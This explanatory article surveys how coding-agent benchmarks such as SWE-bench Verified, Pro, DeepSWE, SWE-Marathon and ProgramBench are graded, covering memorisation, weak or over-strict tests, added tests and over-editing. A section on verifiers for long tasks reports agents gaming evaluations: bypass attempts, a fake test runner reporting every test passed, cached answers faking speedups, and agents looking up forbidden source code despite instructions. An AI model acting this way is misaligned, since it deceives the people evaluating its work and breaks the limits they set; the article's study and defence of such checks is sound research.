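Anthropic gave less information about a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes a footnote to the launch announcement, which says the model's lead over Opus 4.6 holds without the suspicious tasks. The announcement gives a Pro score of 64.3% but no score without those tasks. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI also attached a warning about memorisation to the Pro score in its GPT-5.5 announcement. He proposes that every published score should come with an audit trail, including the unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leakage and a second score on any cleaner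 set of tasks.

### Telling memory from inference

Memorised knowledge probably explains much of the excess on Verified. The best models pass at least roughly two thirds of the tasks that OpenAI considers broken, about twice the rate of the leading public submissions on a similar list. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows one way this can happen. Better inference from the surrounding code surely explains some of the excess too. On Pro there is less excess to explain, at least at a score of 80.3%, and less evidence that models have memorised the fixes.

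Aggarwal and Hu suggest an experiment that could distinguish recall from inference. Researchers would ask models for the unstated details of each over-strict task, once with only the issue and once with the repository as well, and compare models released at different times. A model that can name `get_annotation` without seeing any of Pylint's code has probably memorised the name, while one that needs to read the code first is more likely to be inferring it.

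## Adding tests that reject wrong patches

Weak tests give agents credit for patches that do not work, which is the opposite error from over-strict tests. The task django-10973 is to change how Django passes a database password to the PostgreSQL client program. The new code puts the password in an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives when it starts. Python accepts only text there, so the reference patch first converts the password to text. Twenty-five agent patches left out this conversion and still passed, because the tests use only passwords that are already text, such as "secret". In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues added a test with a password that is not text, and all 25 patches failed it.

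With tests like this one, a patch earns credit only if it also works on inputs that the developer never tested.

### Reading the patches that passed

The simplest way to find wrong patches is to read them. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, examined 251 patches that SWE-agent had written with GPT-4 and that had passed every test in the original SWE-bench. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the human fix:

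| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The issue or its comments gave away the solution | 82 | 32.7% |
| Incorrect | 32 | 12.7% |
| Incomplete | 37 | 14.7% |
| Changed different files or functions from the reference | 9 | 3.6% |
| Correct but different from the reference | 76 | 30.3% |
| Correct and more thorough than the reference | 15 | 6.0% |

Aleithan and colleagues blame weak tests for the incorrect, incomplete and misplaced fixes, which make up 31% of the total. Some of the nine misplaced fixes may be correct, since developers can often fix a bug in more than one place.

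The paper's main result is that the resolve rate falls from 12.47% to 3.97%, but most of that fall comes from removing the 82 patches with leaked solutions, which presumably work, and 35 others whose logs did not confirm a pass. Removing only the 78 patches that the paper attributes to weak tests would lower the rate from 10.9% to 7.5%.

### Finding inputs on which two patches differ

A new test can check every later patch, while reviewers have to start again with every new agent. Two projects in 2025 generated such tests by comparing agents' patches with the reference patches.

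One example in *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes from Seaborn, a plotting library. The issue asks for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its inputs, *x* and *y*. The original test has values missing from both. *UTBoost* used GPT-4o to write more tests, including one with a value missing only from *x*. On that test, a patch from an IBM agent stops with an error because it drops the missing values from each list separately, which leaves the lists with different lengths.

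Whenever the two patches gave different results, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were inadequate. They found 26 tasks in Verified with inadequate tests. Agents had produced 584 patches that passed the original tests for these tasks, and 92 of those patches were wrong.

They also found that the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs had recorded wrong test names or results for 271 of Verified's 500 tasks. In one Django task, it mistook the comment "Regression for #9362" for a test name. Fixing the program exposed 79 wrong passes, and the two fixes together exposed 169.

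SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on 877 passing patches from three agents. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) broke something that worked with the reference patch. Running the full suites lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average. Benchmark builders could easily adopt this change because the tests already exist, although they would have to leave out checks of coding style.

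Wang, Pradel and Liu then built PatchDiff, which gives a language model the agent's patch and the reference patch and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It found such tests for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). In one SymPy task, SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with evaluation turned off. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy also accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates.

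A difference from the reference is often not clearly a fault, though. The researchers studied 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issue did not specify which behaviour was right. One of these 51 patches fixed a crash when users save a Matplotlib figure. It leaves the reloaded figure without a canvas (the object it is drawn on), whereas the reference patch keeps the canvas available, and the issue does not specify which result is correct.

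Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11.0% of the passing patches are wrong, counting only the clear cases. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about what counts as wrong when the issue doesn't specify the correct behavior.

### How SWE-ABS builds its tests

PatchDiff looks for faults in patches that agents have already written. SWE-ABS also invents wrong patches of its own, so it can catch mistakes that no agent has made yet. By default, GPT-5 does the writing:

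1. **Initial tests.** GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, then writes new tests for unusual inputs.
2. **Removing details specific to the reference.** GPT-5 checks its tests for demands that the issue does not make. In one Astropy task, a test required the exact text of an error message. The revised test looks only for a few key words and the names of the columns involved.
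3. **Program slicing.** A program traces which lines of code affect the changed lines and which lines they affect. It searches only within the same function or class.
4. **Coverage-guided tests.** A tool records which of those lines the tests run, and GPT-5 writes tests for the lines they miss.
5. **Mutants.** GPT-5 writes up to two wrong patches per task that still pass the original tests. Language models then vote on whether each one is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the reference.
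6. **Tests that reject the mutants.** If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, GPT-5 adds a test that it fails and the reference passes. If a mutant equivalent to the reference fails, GPT-5 loosens the tests responsible.

The last two steps adapt mutation testing, in which engineers deliberately add faults to a program to see whether its tests catch them. Traditional tools make mechanical changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. GPT-5's mutants are closer to the mistakes a careless programmer might make. Another Astropy task involves a case-insensitive file format that marks missing values with "NO". The reference patch accepts any capitalization, while the mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but rejects "No". The mutant passes the original tests because they contain only the first two forms.

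Yu, Cao and colleagues measured how much each stage contributes. They count a task as strengthened if at least one patch that used to pass now fails:

| Tests in use | Tasks strengthened | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With coverage-guided tests | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests against mutants as well | 251 | 14.6 points |

Most of the effect came from asking a strong model for more tests. Coverage added little, since a test can run a faulty line without checking its result. The mutants added more, and better ones might add more again. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, report that existing methods for generating mutants with language models often produce mutants that are redundant or differ from real bugs.

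### What the new tests did to the leaderboard

The final tests strengthened 50.2% of Verified's tasks. They rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches.

All 30 agents changed rank. These five show how much the effect varied:

| Agent | Original score | With SWE-ABS | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 → 5 |
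| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 → 1 |
| TRAE, June 2025 version | 75.2% | 58.0% | 7 → 18 |
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 64.2% | 8 → 2 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 61.2% | 20 → 11 |

The reshuffle is less dramatic than it looks, because only 8.4 points had separated first place from thirtieth. Yu, Cao and colleagues also regraded 29 models that had all run in the same simple harness, with original scores from 8.0% to 74.4%. Of these, 17 kept their rank and none moved more than three places. Weak tests mainly distort comparisons between agents with similar scores, which are common on a nearly saturated benchmark.

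The new tests also widened the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the top 30 from 8.4 to 12.8 points, or from about three standard errors to about four. Some of the extra spread is probably noise, because the researchers chose the agents for their high scores on the original tests.

On a sample of 150 Pro tasks, SWE-ABS strengthened 97 (64.7%) and lowered scores by 16.5 points on average. These figures are not strictly comparable with those for Verified. The Pro sample includes only tasks that some agent had passed, which tends to raise the share strengthened, because a task that no agent has passed can't count as strengthened. But Pro had only 13 agents to supply patches, so the new tests had fewer chances to reject one. The results still show that harder tasks do not automatically come with better tests.

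### Whether the new tests reject correct patches

The lower scores are more accurate only if most of the patches the new tests reject are wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 Verified tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests requiring details of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests before calculating the final results.

In one of these tasks, the testing tool pytest crashes when it displays certain parameters. The human fix shortens the displayed text to 42 characters. The generated tests required this limit, although the issue doesn't set one and the function used in the fix allows 240 characters by default.

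Without the 53 tasks that had repaired tests, most of the effect remains: the tests reject 1,683 patches (15.2%), and the average score falls by 11.2 points.

The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with unsuitable tests. The figure does not measure the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

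Two of the researchers also examined 100 rejected patches. They attributed 47 rejections to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes and the rest to smaller categories, such as wrong data types. No category was for correct patches, which is encouraging, but the reviewers were sorting errors into types and may not have asked whether each patch was wrong.

Some faults are indisputable. One patch for Sphinx, a documentation tool, turns the valid Python expression `A[()]` into the invalid `A[]`. The missing text conversion in django-10973 is more debatable, because the issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, does not mention non-text passwords. Wang, Pradel and Liu might well have left that patch undecided, as they did with two thirds of the patches they inspected. PatchDiff looks for any difference in behaviour, which explains part of the contrast with SWE-ABS, but the SWE-ABS reviewers also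 seem to have applied a stricter standard.

The automatic safeguard in step 6 is also weak. It needs correct patches that differ from the reference, but GPT-5 is instructed to write wrong ones, so it produces correct ones only by accident. The paper's example of an equivalent mutant differs from the reference only by a missing comment. Such a mutant cannot reveal an over-strict test, because it runs the same code as the reference.

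### How well agents' tests judge patches

A better check would use many correct patches with different designs. *SWEPatchTest* does this for tests that agents write. It runs them on 27,749 patches that pass the official tests and 54,830 that fail them, or about 45 passing and 89 failing patches per task on average.

| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks judged perfectly |
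|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

A set of tests judges a task perfectly if it fails on the original buggy code, passes with the reference patch, and correctly accepts or rejects every other patch. GPT-5.6-sol's tests did this on 57 of the 619 tasks, the most of any model, but its lead over Opus 5 could be due to chance.

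These error rates would badly distort a leaderboard. An agent that truly solved 80% of the tasks would score about 42% on GPT-5.6-sol's tests and about 66% on Opus 4.8's. A true lead of 10 points would shrink to about 4 on GPT-5.6-sol's tests and about 5 on Opus 4.8's, so the more lenient tests would separate agents slightly better, even though they let more wrong patches through.

In one task, the web server Caddy fails to start when a setting called `default_bind` lists several addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6-sol's test ignores it. GPT-5.6-sol's test also requires an error when the setting is empty, which the official tests don't. The issue mentions neither requirement. The new test correctly fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference, but it also rejects about half of the correct patches, a problem that checking it only against the reference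 would have missed.

*SWEPatchTest* assumes the official tests are correct, so some of these disagreements may come from errors in the official tests. To limit this, the team removed tasks with poor official tests, which left 461 of Pro's 731 public tasks at that stage. It also removed tasks for which most models could easily write a test that reproduces the bug, so the results probably understate how well agents do on ordinary tasks. SWE-ABS also has access to the reference patch and uses people to inspect the tests. Its error rates are presumably lower, but the results for agents' tests show why that inspection matters.

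### Lower scores under the same ceiling

Added tests can lower an agent's score but never raise it, and the reference still scores 100% because it has to pass them too. With SWE-ABS's added tests, the best of the 30 agents scores 34.6 points below 100% instead of 21.2. The 15 patches that Aleithan and colleagues judged more thorough than the human fixes would score no higher with added tests.

The drop in scores from stronger tests is also temporary. Yu, Cao and colleagues suggest strengthening benchmarks regularly and using the stronger tests to train agents. Such training could make agents' code more robust, but it would push their scores back towards 100%.

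*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends rerunning stronger tests on the stored patches of every system under comparison. It treats the corrected score as an upper bound, since some wrong patches may still pass. The score is an upper bound only if neither the old tests nor the new ones reject correct patches. An agent that failed pylint-4551 because it gave a function a different name from the one the tests expect would still fail after more tests are added.

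### Counting the share of tests passed

Benchmarks could also treat robustness as a matter of degree. If task *i* has $K_i$ added tests, and $t_{ij}(p)$ is 1 when patch *p* passes test *j* and 0 when it fails, its robustness score is

$$r_i(p) = \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{j=1}^{K_i} t_{ij}(p).$$

Suppose django-10973 had ten added tests, nine with text passwords and one with a number. A patch that doesn't convert the password to text would pass nine of the ten. Scoring it by the fraction of tests passed would give it 0.9 instead of 0, which would distinguish it from a patch that fails on every password.

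But the score would depend heavily on which tests builders chose. If they added nine more tests with numeric passwords, the same patch would pass only 9 of 19 tests and score 0.47. Builders would have to group tests that check the same behaviour and give each group a fixed weight. They should also require a patch to pass the original tests first, or an agent that changed nothing could earn points for behaviour that already worked.

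Like other forms of partial credit, this score could not show that a patch is better than the reference, which passes every added test.

### Tests that the reference might fail

That changes if builders base the tests on a specification, a description of what the program should do, and keep them even when the reference patch fails them. In the invented blogging program from earlier, the human fix removed duplicate tags but also changed the order of the writer's tags. Suppose a specification required the program to show each tag once, keep the writer's spelling, and keep the writer's order.

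| The function returns | Each tag once | Same spelling | Same order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorted(set(tags))` (reference) | Yes | Yes | No | 2/3 |
| `sorted({t.lower() for t in tags})` | Yes | No | No | 1/3 |
| `list(dict.fromkeys(tags))` | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3/3 |

The last patch failed the developer's test but scores higher here than the human fix. The human fix scores 2/3, which leaves a third of the scale above it.

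Human fixes would probably lose points on stricter tests too, as HumanEval's reference solutions did. But a patch that handles more cases than the reference is not always better. Of the 22 patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu found to be wrong, eight failed because of faulty changes in behaviour that the reference did not make.

The existing methods for adding tests are not designed to find errors in the reference patch. UTBoost assumes that the reference is correct, and when a PatchDiff test fails with both patches, a model rewrites the test until the reference passes. Coverage and mutation scores, the usual measures of test quality, don't solve this problem either. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) studied tests written by 11 language models and found that these scores can be informative when the code under test is probably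 free of bugs and the aim is to catch later mistakes. Benchmark developers can't assume the code is free of bugs when they are checking whether the human fix is wrong.

Builders would also have to state all three rules in the task description. Otherwise, a hidden test for the writer's order would be as over-strict as the developer's test for alphabetical order. Stating the rules would make the task easier, as Pro's lists of requirements do.

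Agents cannot yet write such tests reliably from the issue. On *SWEPatchTest*, Claude Opus 5's tests failed on the buggy code and passed with the reference patch in 68% of tasks. The remaining 32% are poor evidence that the reference patches are wrong, because its tests also rejected a third of the patches that pass the official tests. For now, people would have to examine every test that the reference patch fails and decide whether the test or the patch is wrong.

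## Harder tasks graded the same way

The most common response to saturation is to build a new benchmark with longer or newer tasks. Scores drop, which leaves agents more room to improve. But most of these benchmarks still include a reference solution that has to pass the tests, and an agent that passes gets full marks, with no extra credit for a better solution.

### DeepSWE

Datacurve, the startup that audited Pro, released DeepSWE in late May 2026. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 original tasks in 91 active open-source repositories. Datacurve never submitted the solutions to those projects, so a model trained before the release cannot have seen them. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, from DeepLearning.AI, quotes a task that asks the agent to let users of the ABS programming language write `value[start:end:step]`. Its prompts are about half as long as Pro's, but its solutions need about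 5.5 times as much code.

Pro takes its tests from the developers' commits. Datacurve wrote tests by hand to check what the software does, regardless of how the code is written. This should result in fewer over-strict tests, but it does not raise the ceiling.

Models that had scored close together on Pro scored far apart on the new tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 70%, sixteen points ahead of its nearest competitor according to VentureBeat, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 5%.

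Claude Fable 5 led Datacurve's June results with 70%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 37%. Other models soon caught up. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a page that tracks published scores, lists Datacurve's September results for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra at 74.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8%. Developers have reported slightly higher scores for their own models. Meta reported 79.0% for Muse Wonder, Google reported 77.9% for Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic reported 74.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

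The top ten scores on that page range from 73.7% to 79.0%. With 113 tasks, that gap is about one standard error by the unpaired method. The leading models are therefore hard to rank with DeepSWE, even though they still fail more than a fifth of its tasks. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, the benchmark has stagnated but not saturated, assuming that agents can solve most of the remaining tasks.

DeepSWE's top score rose much more slowly than Pro's, which went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But DeepSWE's first leader already scored 70%, which left far less room to improve.

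### Testing the answer key

Days after the release, Kim ran each reference solution through its own verifier (*Auditing DeepSWE*, 2026). At first all 113 failed because Kim's machine lacked a plugin that the grading software needs. With the plugin installed, 109 passed. The other four failed again when Kim ran each one alone. The whole check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar.

Kim did not establish why the four failed. The tasks could be broken, the tests could be flaky (passing on some runs and failing on others), or the outside software the tasks depend on could have changed. According to the June revision notes on the DeepSWE (2026) website, Datacurve fixed changed dependencies and removed flaky tests in some tasks. These changes may have repaired the four tasks, and rerunning Kim's check on the new version would show whether they did.

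If no patch can pass those four tasks, the highest possible score is 96.5%. That is a small loss compared with Pro, where OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks broken. However, Kim's check finds only tests that the reference solution fails, so it would miss an over-strict test that only the reference can pass.

The four failures also lowered the score of DeepSWE's reference solutions to 96.5%, so an agent could in principle score higher. Kim's recommendation to fix or exclude the four tasks is sensible, but it would return the reference score to 100%, which no agent could beat.

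The June revision also changed how Datacurve runs and grades the agents. Most scores moved by less than four points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37% and GPT-5.5 at medium effort rose from 48% to 54%. Some of this movement is probably variation between runs. Even so, both increases are larger than the gap between first and tenth place on the later list.

### Refactoring across many files

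Another way to make tasks harder is to require larger changes. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 170 tasks built from refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The mean reference patch changes 261.6 lines in 11.5 files, compared with 107.4 lines in 4.1 files for Pro. In the largest task, from NASA's F Prime flight software, the developers changed 244 files, including tests.

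Shi and colleagues kept a task only if its reference patch passed. Experts then rewrote the description and removed tests that were too strict or checked unstated behaviour. This is difficult for a refactoring because the program should behave the same before and after, so a test that checks only behaviour already passes on the old code. Some tests have to depend on the new structure, which the description has to specify, so an agent that finds a cleaner way to organise the code may fail.

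The best result was 41.2%, from GPT-5.2 in the OpenHands harness. The same model scored only 21.8% in mini-SWE-agent. Shi and colleagues describe the benchmark as unsaturated, but their August 2026 paper tested older models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models would probably score higher, so the headroom is likely smaller than it appears in the paper.

The two agents that the researchers studied closely often found the central code but failed to update other places that depended on it, a weakness that small bug fixes could not reveal. They rarely changed more than ten files, while about one in ten reference patches changes more than 20. An agent can change fewer files than the developer without making a mistake, as some of the multi-file tasks in Verified showed, but in these harder tasks the leftover inconsistencies made the tests fail.

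### Projects that take weeks

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set much longer tasks in *SWE-Marathon*. They estimate that each of the 20 would take a human expert between 40 and 400 hours. One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers, in another programming language. Another is to build a working copy of the chat program Slack. Agents get between two and ten hours per task.

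The team ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, and none solved more than 30%. Agents got stuck in ways that short tasks rarely reveal. For example, one made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Of 526 failures the researchers classified, 31% were timeouts and 42% were submissions that did not work. Nearly all showed signs of poor checking, which suggests that better testing by the agent might have exposed the fault before submission.

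The final score on most tasks is pass or fail on a large set of hidden checks. The team accepted a task only if the human-written reference solution passed and an agent that did nothing failed. On these tasks, as on SWE-bench, an agent therefore cannot score higher than the reference solution.

### Building on the agent's own code

In all of these benchmarks, the agent starts from code that someone else prepared. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests, but the agent starts each new request from the code it left after the previous one, so it has to work with its own earlier decisions. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for version 5.1 of the Lua language, then upgrades it one version at a time to 5.5.

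An agent solves a task only if it passes every step. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of nine models, passed 56.8% of the steps but solved 18.5% of the tasks. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model.

Requiring every step lowers scores even if no single step is very hard. If an agent passes each step with probability *q*, independently of the others, it completes a task of *K* steps with probability

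$$P = q^K.$$

The median task has eight steps:

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of completing eight steps |
|---|---|
| 57% | 1% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 98% | 85% |
| 99% | 92% |

Opus 5.5 solved far more than 1% of the tasks, so its passes must come in clusters. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Inherited mistakes probably explain part of the gap. But some tasks are easier at every step, and some models are weaker throughout, which would produce the same pattern. Zeng and colleagues propose separating these effects by letting agents start each step from the reference code instead of their own.

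The table also shows that chained tasks separate strong agents better. Two agents that pass 98% and 99% of individual steps are almost impossible to tell apart on single tasks, but their scores differ by about seven points on chains of eight steps. Chaining widens the gaps between top agents that partial credit narrows, so a chained benchmark should take longer to saturate.

Chaining steps together magnifies grading errors in the same way. If a verifier wrongly rejected 1% of correct steps at random, an agent that made no mistakes would pass only about 92% of the eight-step tasks.

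Eighteen of the tasks are about making code faster. To pass a step in these tasks, the agent's code must give correct results and run faster than the reference solution. Claude Fable 5.1 did this at every step in 45.8% of its runs. These passes show that an agent did better than the reference, which a pass on SWE-bench cannot show. But each step is still graded pass or fail, so any further speed doesn't raise the score. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their reference solutions may be much slower than the best possible ones.

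### Rebuilding a program from its executable

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reference patch with an entire program. The agent gets the program's documentation and an executable copy, which it can run as often as it likes but cannot read. It has no source code or internet access. It must write a new program that behaves the same way, in any programming language. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg.

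An AI agent wrote the tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording how the program behaved. Yang and colleagues then discarded any test that the original did not pass every time, and any that a dummy program could pass. The median task has 770 tests.

This method avoids one common cause of over-strict tests. No test requires a particular function name, because the tests don't inspect the code. The agent can find any expected output by running the original program on the same input. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no tests that used undocumented commands or options.

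However, the original program sets the standard even where it is wrong. If it miscounted the lines in an empty file, a test recorded from it would require the wrong count, and a rebuilt program that counted correctly would fail. An agent can write cleaner or faster code than the original, but it gets no more credit than for reproducing the original's behavior exactly.

None of the nine models tested in May 2026 fully rebuilt a single program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Models that all score zero cannot be ranked, just as they couldn't be if they all scored 100%, so Yang and colleagues also report the share of tests passed. They warn that this share is useful only for comparing models, because it does not reliably show how much of the program works and a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw.

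By June, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, had reported scores of 84–93% for Mythos 5 and 79–88% for Claude Opus 4.8. These are almost certainly shares of tests passed, in which case they do not show that either model fully rebuilt even one program. But they leave only 7 to 16 points for improvement over Mythos 5 on the partial-credit scale, a month after the all-or-nothing score was zero.

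Partial credit also depends on the choice of tests. The company Vetto audited the released tasks and made its own set of 50, described in *ProgramBench Vetted*. Its pipeline removes tests that check the same behaviour as others. Vetto had an interest in finding faults because it was promoting its own version, but the concern about repeated tests is sound.

### Freshly collected tasks

SWE-bench Live and SWE-rebench, both from 2025, address memorisation instead of difficulty. They keep adding recent issues from public repositories, so evaluators can test a model on tasks that appeared after its training data ended and whose fixes it cannot have memorised.

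Adding harder tasks graded the same way does not raise the ceiling, because the human fix for each new task still has to pass. It also does not remove the advantage of knowing a project such as Django well.

Using only recent tasks also limits how many are available. SWE-rebench's January 2026 results, for example, are based on about 48. Pooling several months would give more tasks, but the older ones might already be in the training data of the newest models. Scores from different months are hard to compare, since one month's issues may be easier than another's.

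Original tasks can also become contaminated after release. Datacurve publishes DeepSWE's reference solutions along with its tasks, so developers could train later models on them, deliberately or not. The claim that no model has seen the solutions applies only to models trained before May 2026.

### Fewer tasks and wider margins

Long tasks are expensive to write and to run. An average attempt at a SWE-Marathon task used 27.2 million tokens, and Desai and colleagues put the cost of a full evaluation in the tens of thousands of dollars. Builders therefore make fewer of them, which widens the margin of error:

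| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Under 30% | Up to 10 points |
| Multi-step SWE | 69 | 18.5% | Up to 4.7 points |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 79.0% | Up to 3.8 points |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | 170 | 41.2% | 3.8 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 96.0% | 0.9 points |

The figures use the same formula as before. Some are upper limits because averaging several runs per task makes the true error somewhat smaller. Desai and colleagues calculate their error bars as if all 100 runs of an agent were independent. This makes the bars too narrow for predicting performance on other tasks, because repeat runs add no new tasks.

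Room for higher scores is not enough to separate agents whose scores are close. On SWE-Bench ProMax, GPT-5.2 led the two models tied for third by 4.7 points, less than one standard error of the difference. On Multi-step SWE, the top two models are 0.7 points apart, and each has a confidence interval at least 14 points wide. These benchmarks can show large differences, such as Opus 5.5's 18.5% against Grok 4.7's 1.4%. They also show that agents still fail at work that a benchmark of small bug fixes would not have tested.

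### Verifiers for long tasks

A verifier for a one-line fix may need only one new test, but SWE-Marathon's verifier for a Java programming tool makes 68,186 comparisons with an existing tool. In some SWE-Marathon tasks that involve copying a commercial product, an AI agent also clicks through the finished program as a user would, and the final score is the lower of the two results. Each added component can introduce errors, including wrong judgments of the interface by the AI agent.

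Long tasks also give agents time to look for ways around the work. Of the SWE-Marathon runs, 13.8% contained at least one apparent attempt to exploit the environment or the verifier, and 10.2% ended with a submission that included a clear bypass. None of those submissions passed. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26.0% for GPT-5.5. Desai and colleagues point out that these are minimum figures, because their audit would miss an exploit that left no trace.

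Zeng and colleagues attacked their own verifiers before release and fooled several of them. One submission stored the answers to repeated inputs, which made an encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. Another included a fake test runner that reported every test as passed. The team added a defence against each successful attack and checked that the reference solutions still passed.

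Blocking internet access prevents another shortcut. When Yang and colleagues allowed access on ProgramBench but told agents not to cheat, a panel of nine model judges flagged cheating on 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models. Most violations involved looking up the original source code. But the judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks for those models, so detecting cheating afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing it.

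Over-strict tests are also harder to detect when nobody can solve a task. OpenAI found many of the faults in Verified by studying correct patches that the tests had rejected. The 38 Multi-step SWE tasks that no model has solved have no complete agent solutions to compare, so the reference solution is the main evidence that each task is possible. Builders of very hard benchmarks therefore have even more reason to insist that the reference passes.

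## Scoring how little an agent changes

SWE-bench gives a passing patch full credit whether it changes one line or rewrites a whole file, and most of the harder benchmarks do the same. Someone usually has to read a patch before a project merges it. Goel and colleagues cite research showing that larger changes take longer to review and that their size predicts defects. Luo, Keung and colleagues note in *Refine After Generation* (2026) that reviewers object less to length than to the needless changes that long patches tend to contain. Each needless change could break something that the tests do not check.

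Changing more code than the task requires is called over-editing. Researchers measure it in three ways:

| Measure | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relative size | The agent's patch and the developer's | The developer's patch may not be the right size |
| Distance from a minimal fix | The agent's edit and the smallest known repair | Few real bugs have a known smallest repair |
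| Necessity | Test results with and without each piece of the patch | Weak tests make useful code look needless |

### Size relative to the developer's patch

Luo and colleagues took 28 systems from the Verified leaderboard in November 2025 and compared their successful patches with the reference patches. All 28 changed more lines than the developers did. The median system changed 122% more, and its patches added more branches to the code. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) had earlier found that SWE-agent's patches were often longer than the developers' and spread over more files.

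The largest figure, 15,143% more changed lines, belongs to a system from the Chinese company Zai. Of its 341 successful patches, 320 included test edits or leftover scripts for reproducing the bug. Such changes do not explain the typical result, since the system Trae had none in its 376 successful patches and still changed 98% more lines than the developers.

The averaging explains some of the excess. Luo and colleagues calculate a ratio for each task and then average the ratios, so tasks with tiny reference patches weigh heavily in the result. Suppose an agent changes 8 lines where the developer changed 2, and 40 lines where the developer changed 50. The ratios are 4 and 0.8, which average 2.4, so the agent's patches count as 140% larger on average even though it changed fewer lines in total (48 against 52). This weighting matters a good deal in Verified, where tiny reference patches are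 common.

Luo and colleagues also conclude that telling an agent to keep its patch small barely helps. Systems with an explicit instruction changed 209% more lines than the developers did, and systems without one changed 191% more. This is weak evidence about the instruction's effect, because the systems differ in many other ways, and their builders may add such an instruction because their agent writes too much. The researchers describe these results as associations. A better test would give the same model the same task with and without the instruction.

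### Distance from a known minimal fix

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) ran that test in *When Models Edit Too Much*. They took 400 short, working Python functions and put one or two small bugs into each, such as changing `<` to `<=`. Undoing the changes repairs the function, so every task has a known, very small fix. Half of the fixes change a single token (here, one word or symbol of code), and none changes more than two lines.

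Let *C* be the buggy function, *G* the original working one and *M* the model's version. The distance *d* between two versions is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the longer version. The excess is

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C).$$

In a function of 100 tokens, an excess of 0.30 means roughly 30 more token changes than the fix requires.

In one task, a single changed line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including checks on the input and code to handle missing values, and passed the same five tests. The table gives results for four models without extended reasoning. The instruction asked the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible":

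| Model | Pass rate | Excess | Pass rate with instruction | Excess with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 78.2% | 0.285 |

Asking for a small edit works, at least on small functions. Across 50 combinations of model and setting, the instruction cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by 2.3 points. The default figures may be somewhat high, because both versions of the prompt include the phrase "fix and complete", and "complete" could lead the model to add code.

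The excess matches human judgment well. Three developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs, and in 95% of the pairs with a clear majority, the majority found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review. But a large excess does not prove over-editing. In a check of 100 passing repairs with a large excess, 79 contained unnecessary edits and 17 were valid alternative fixes.

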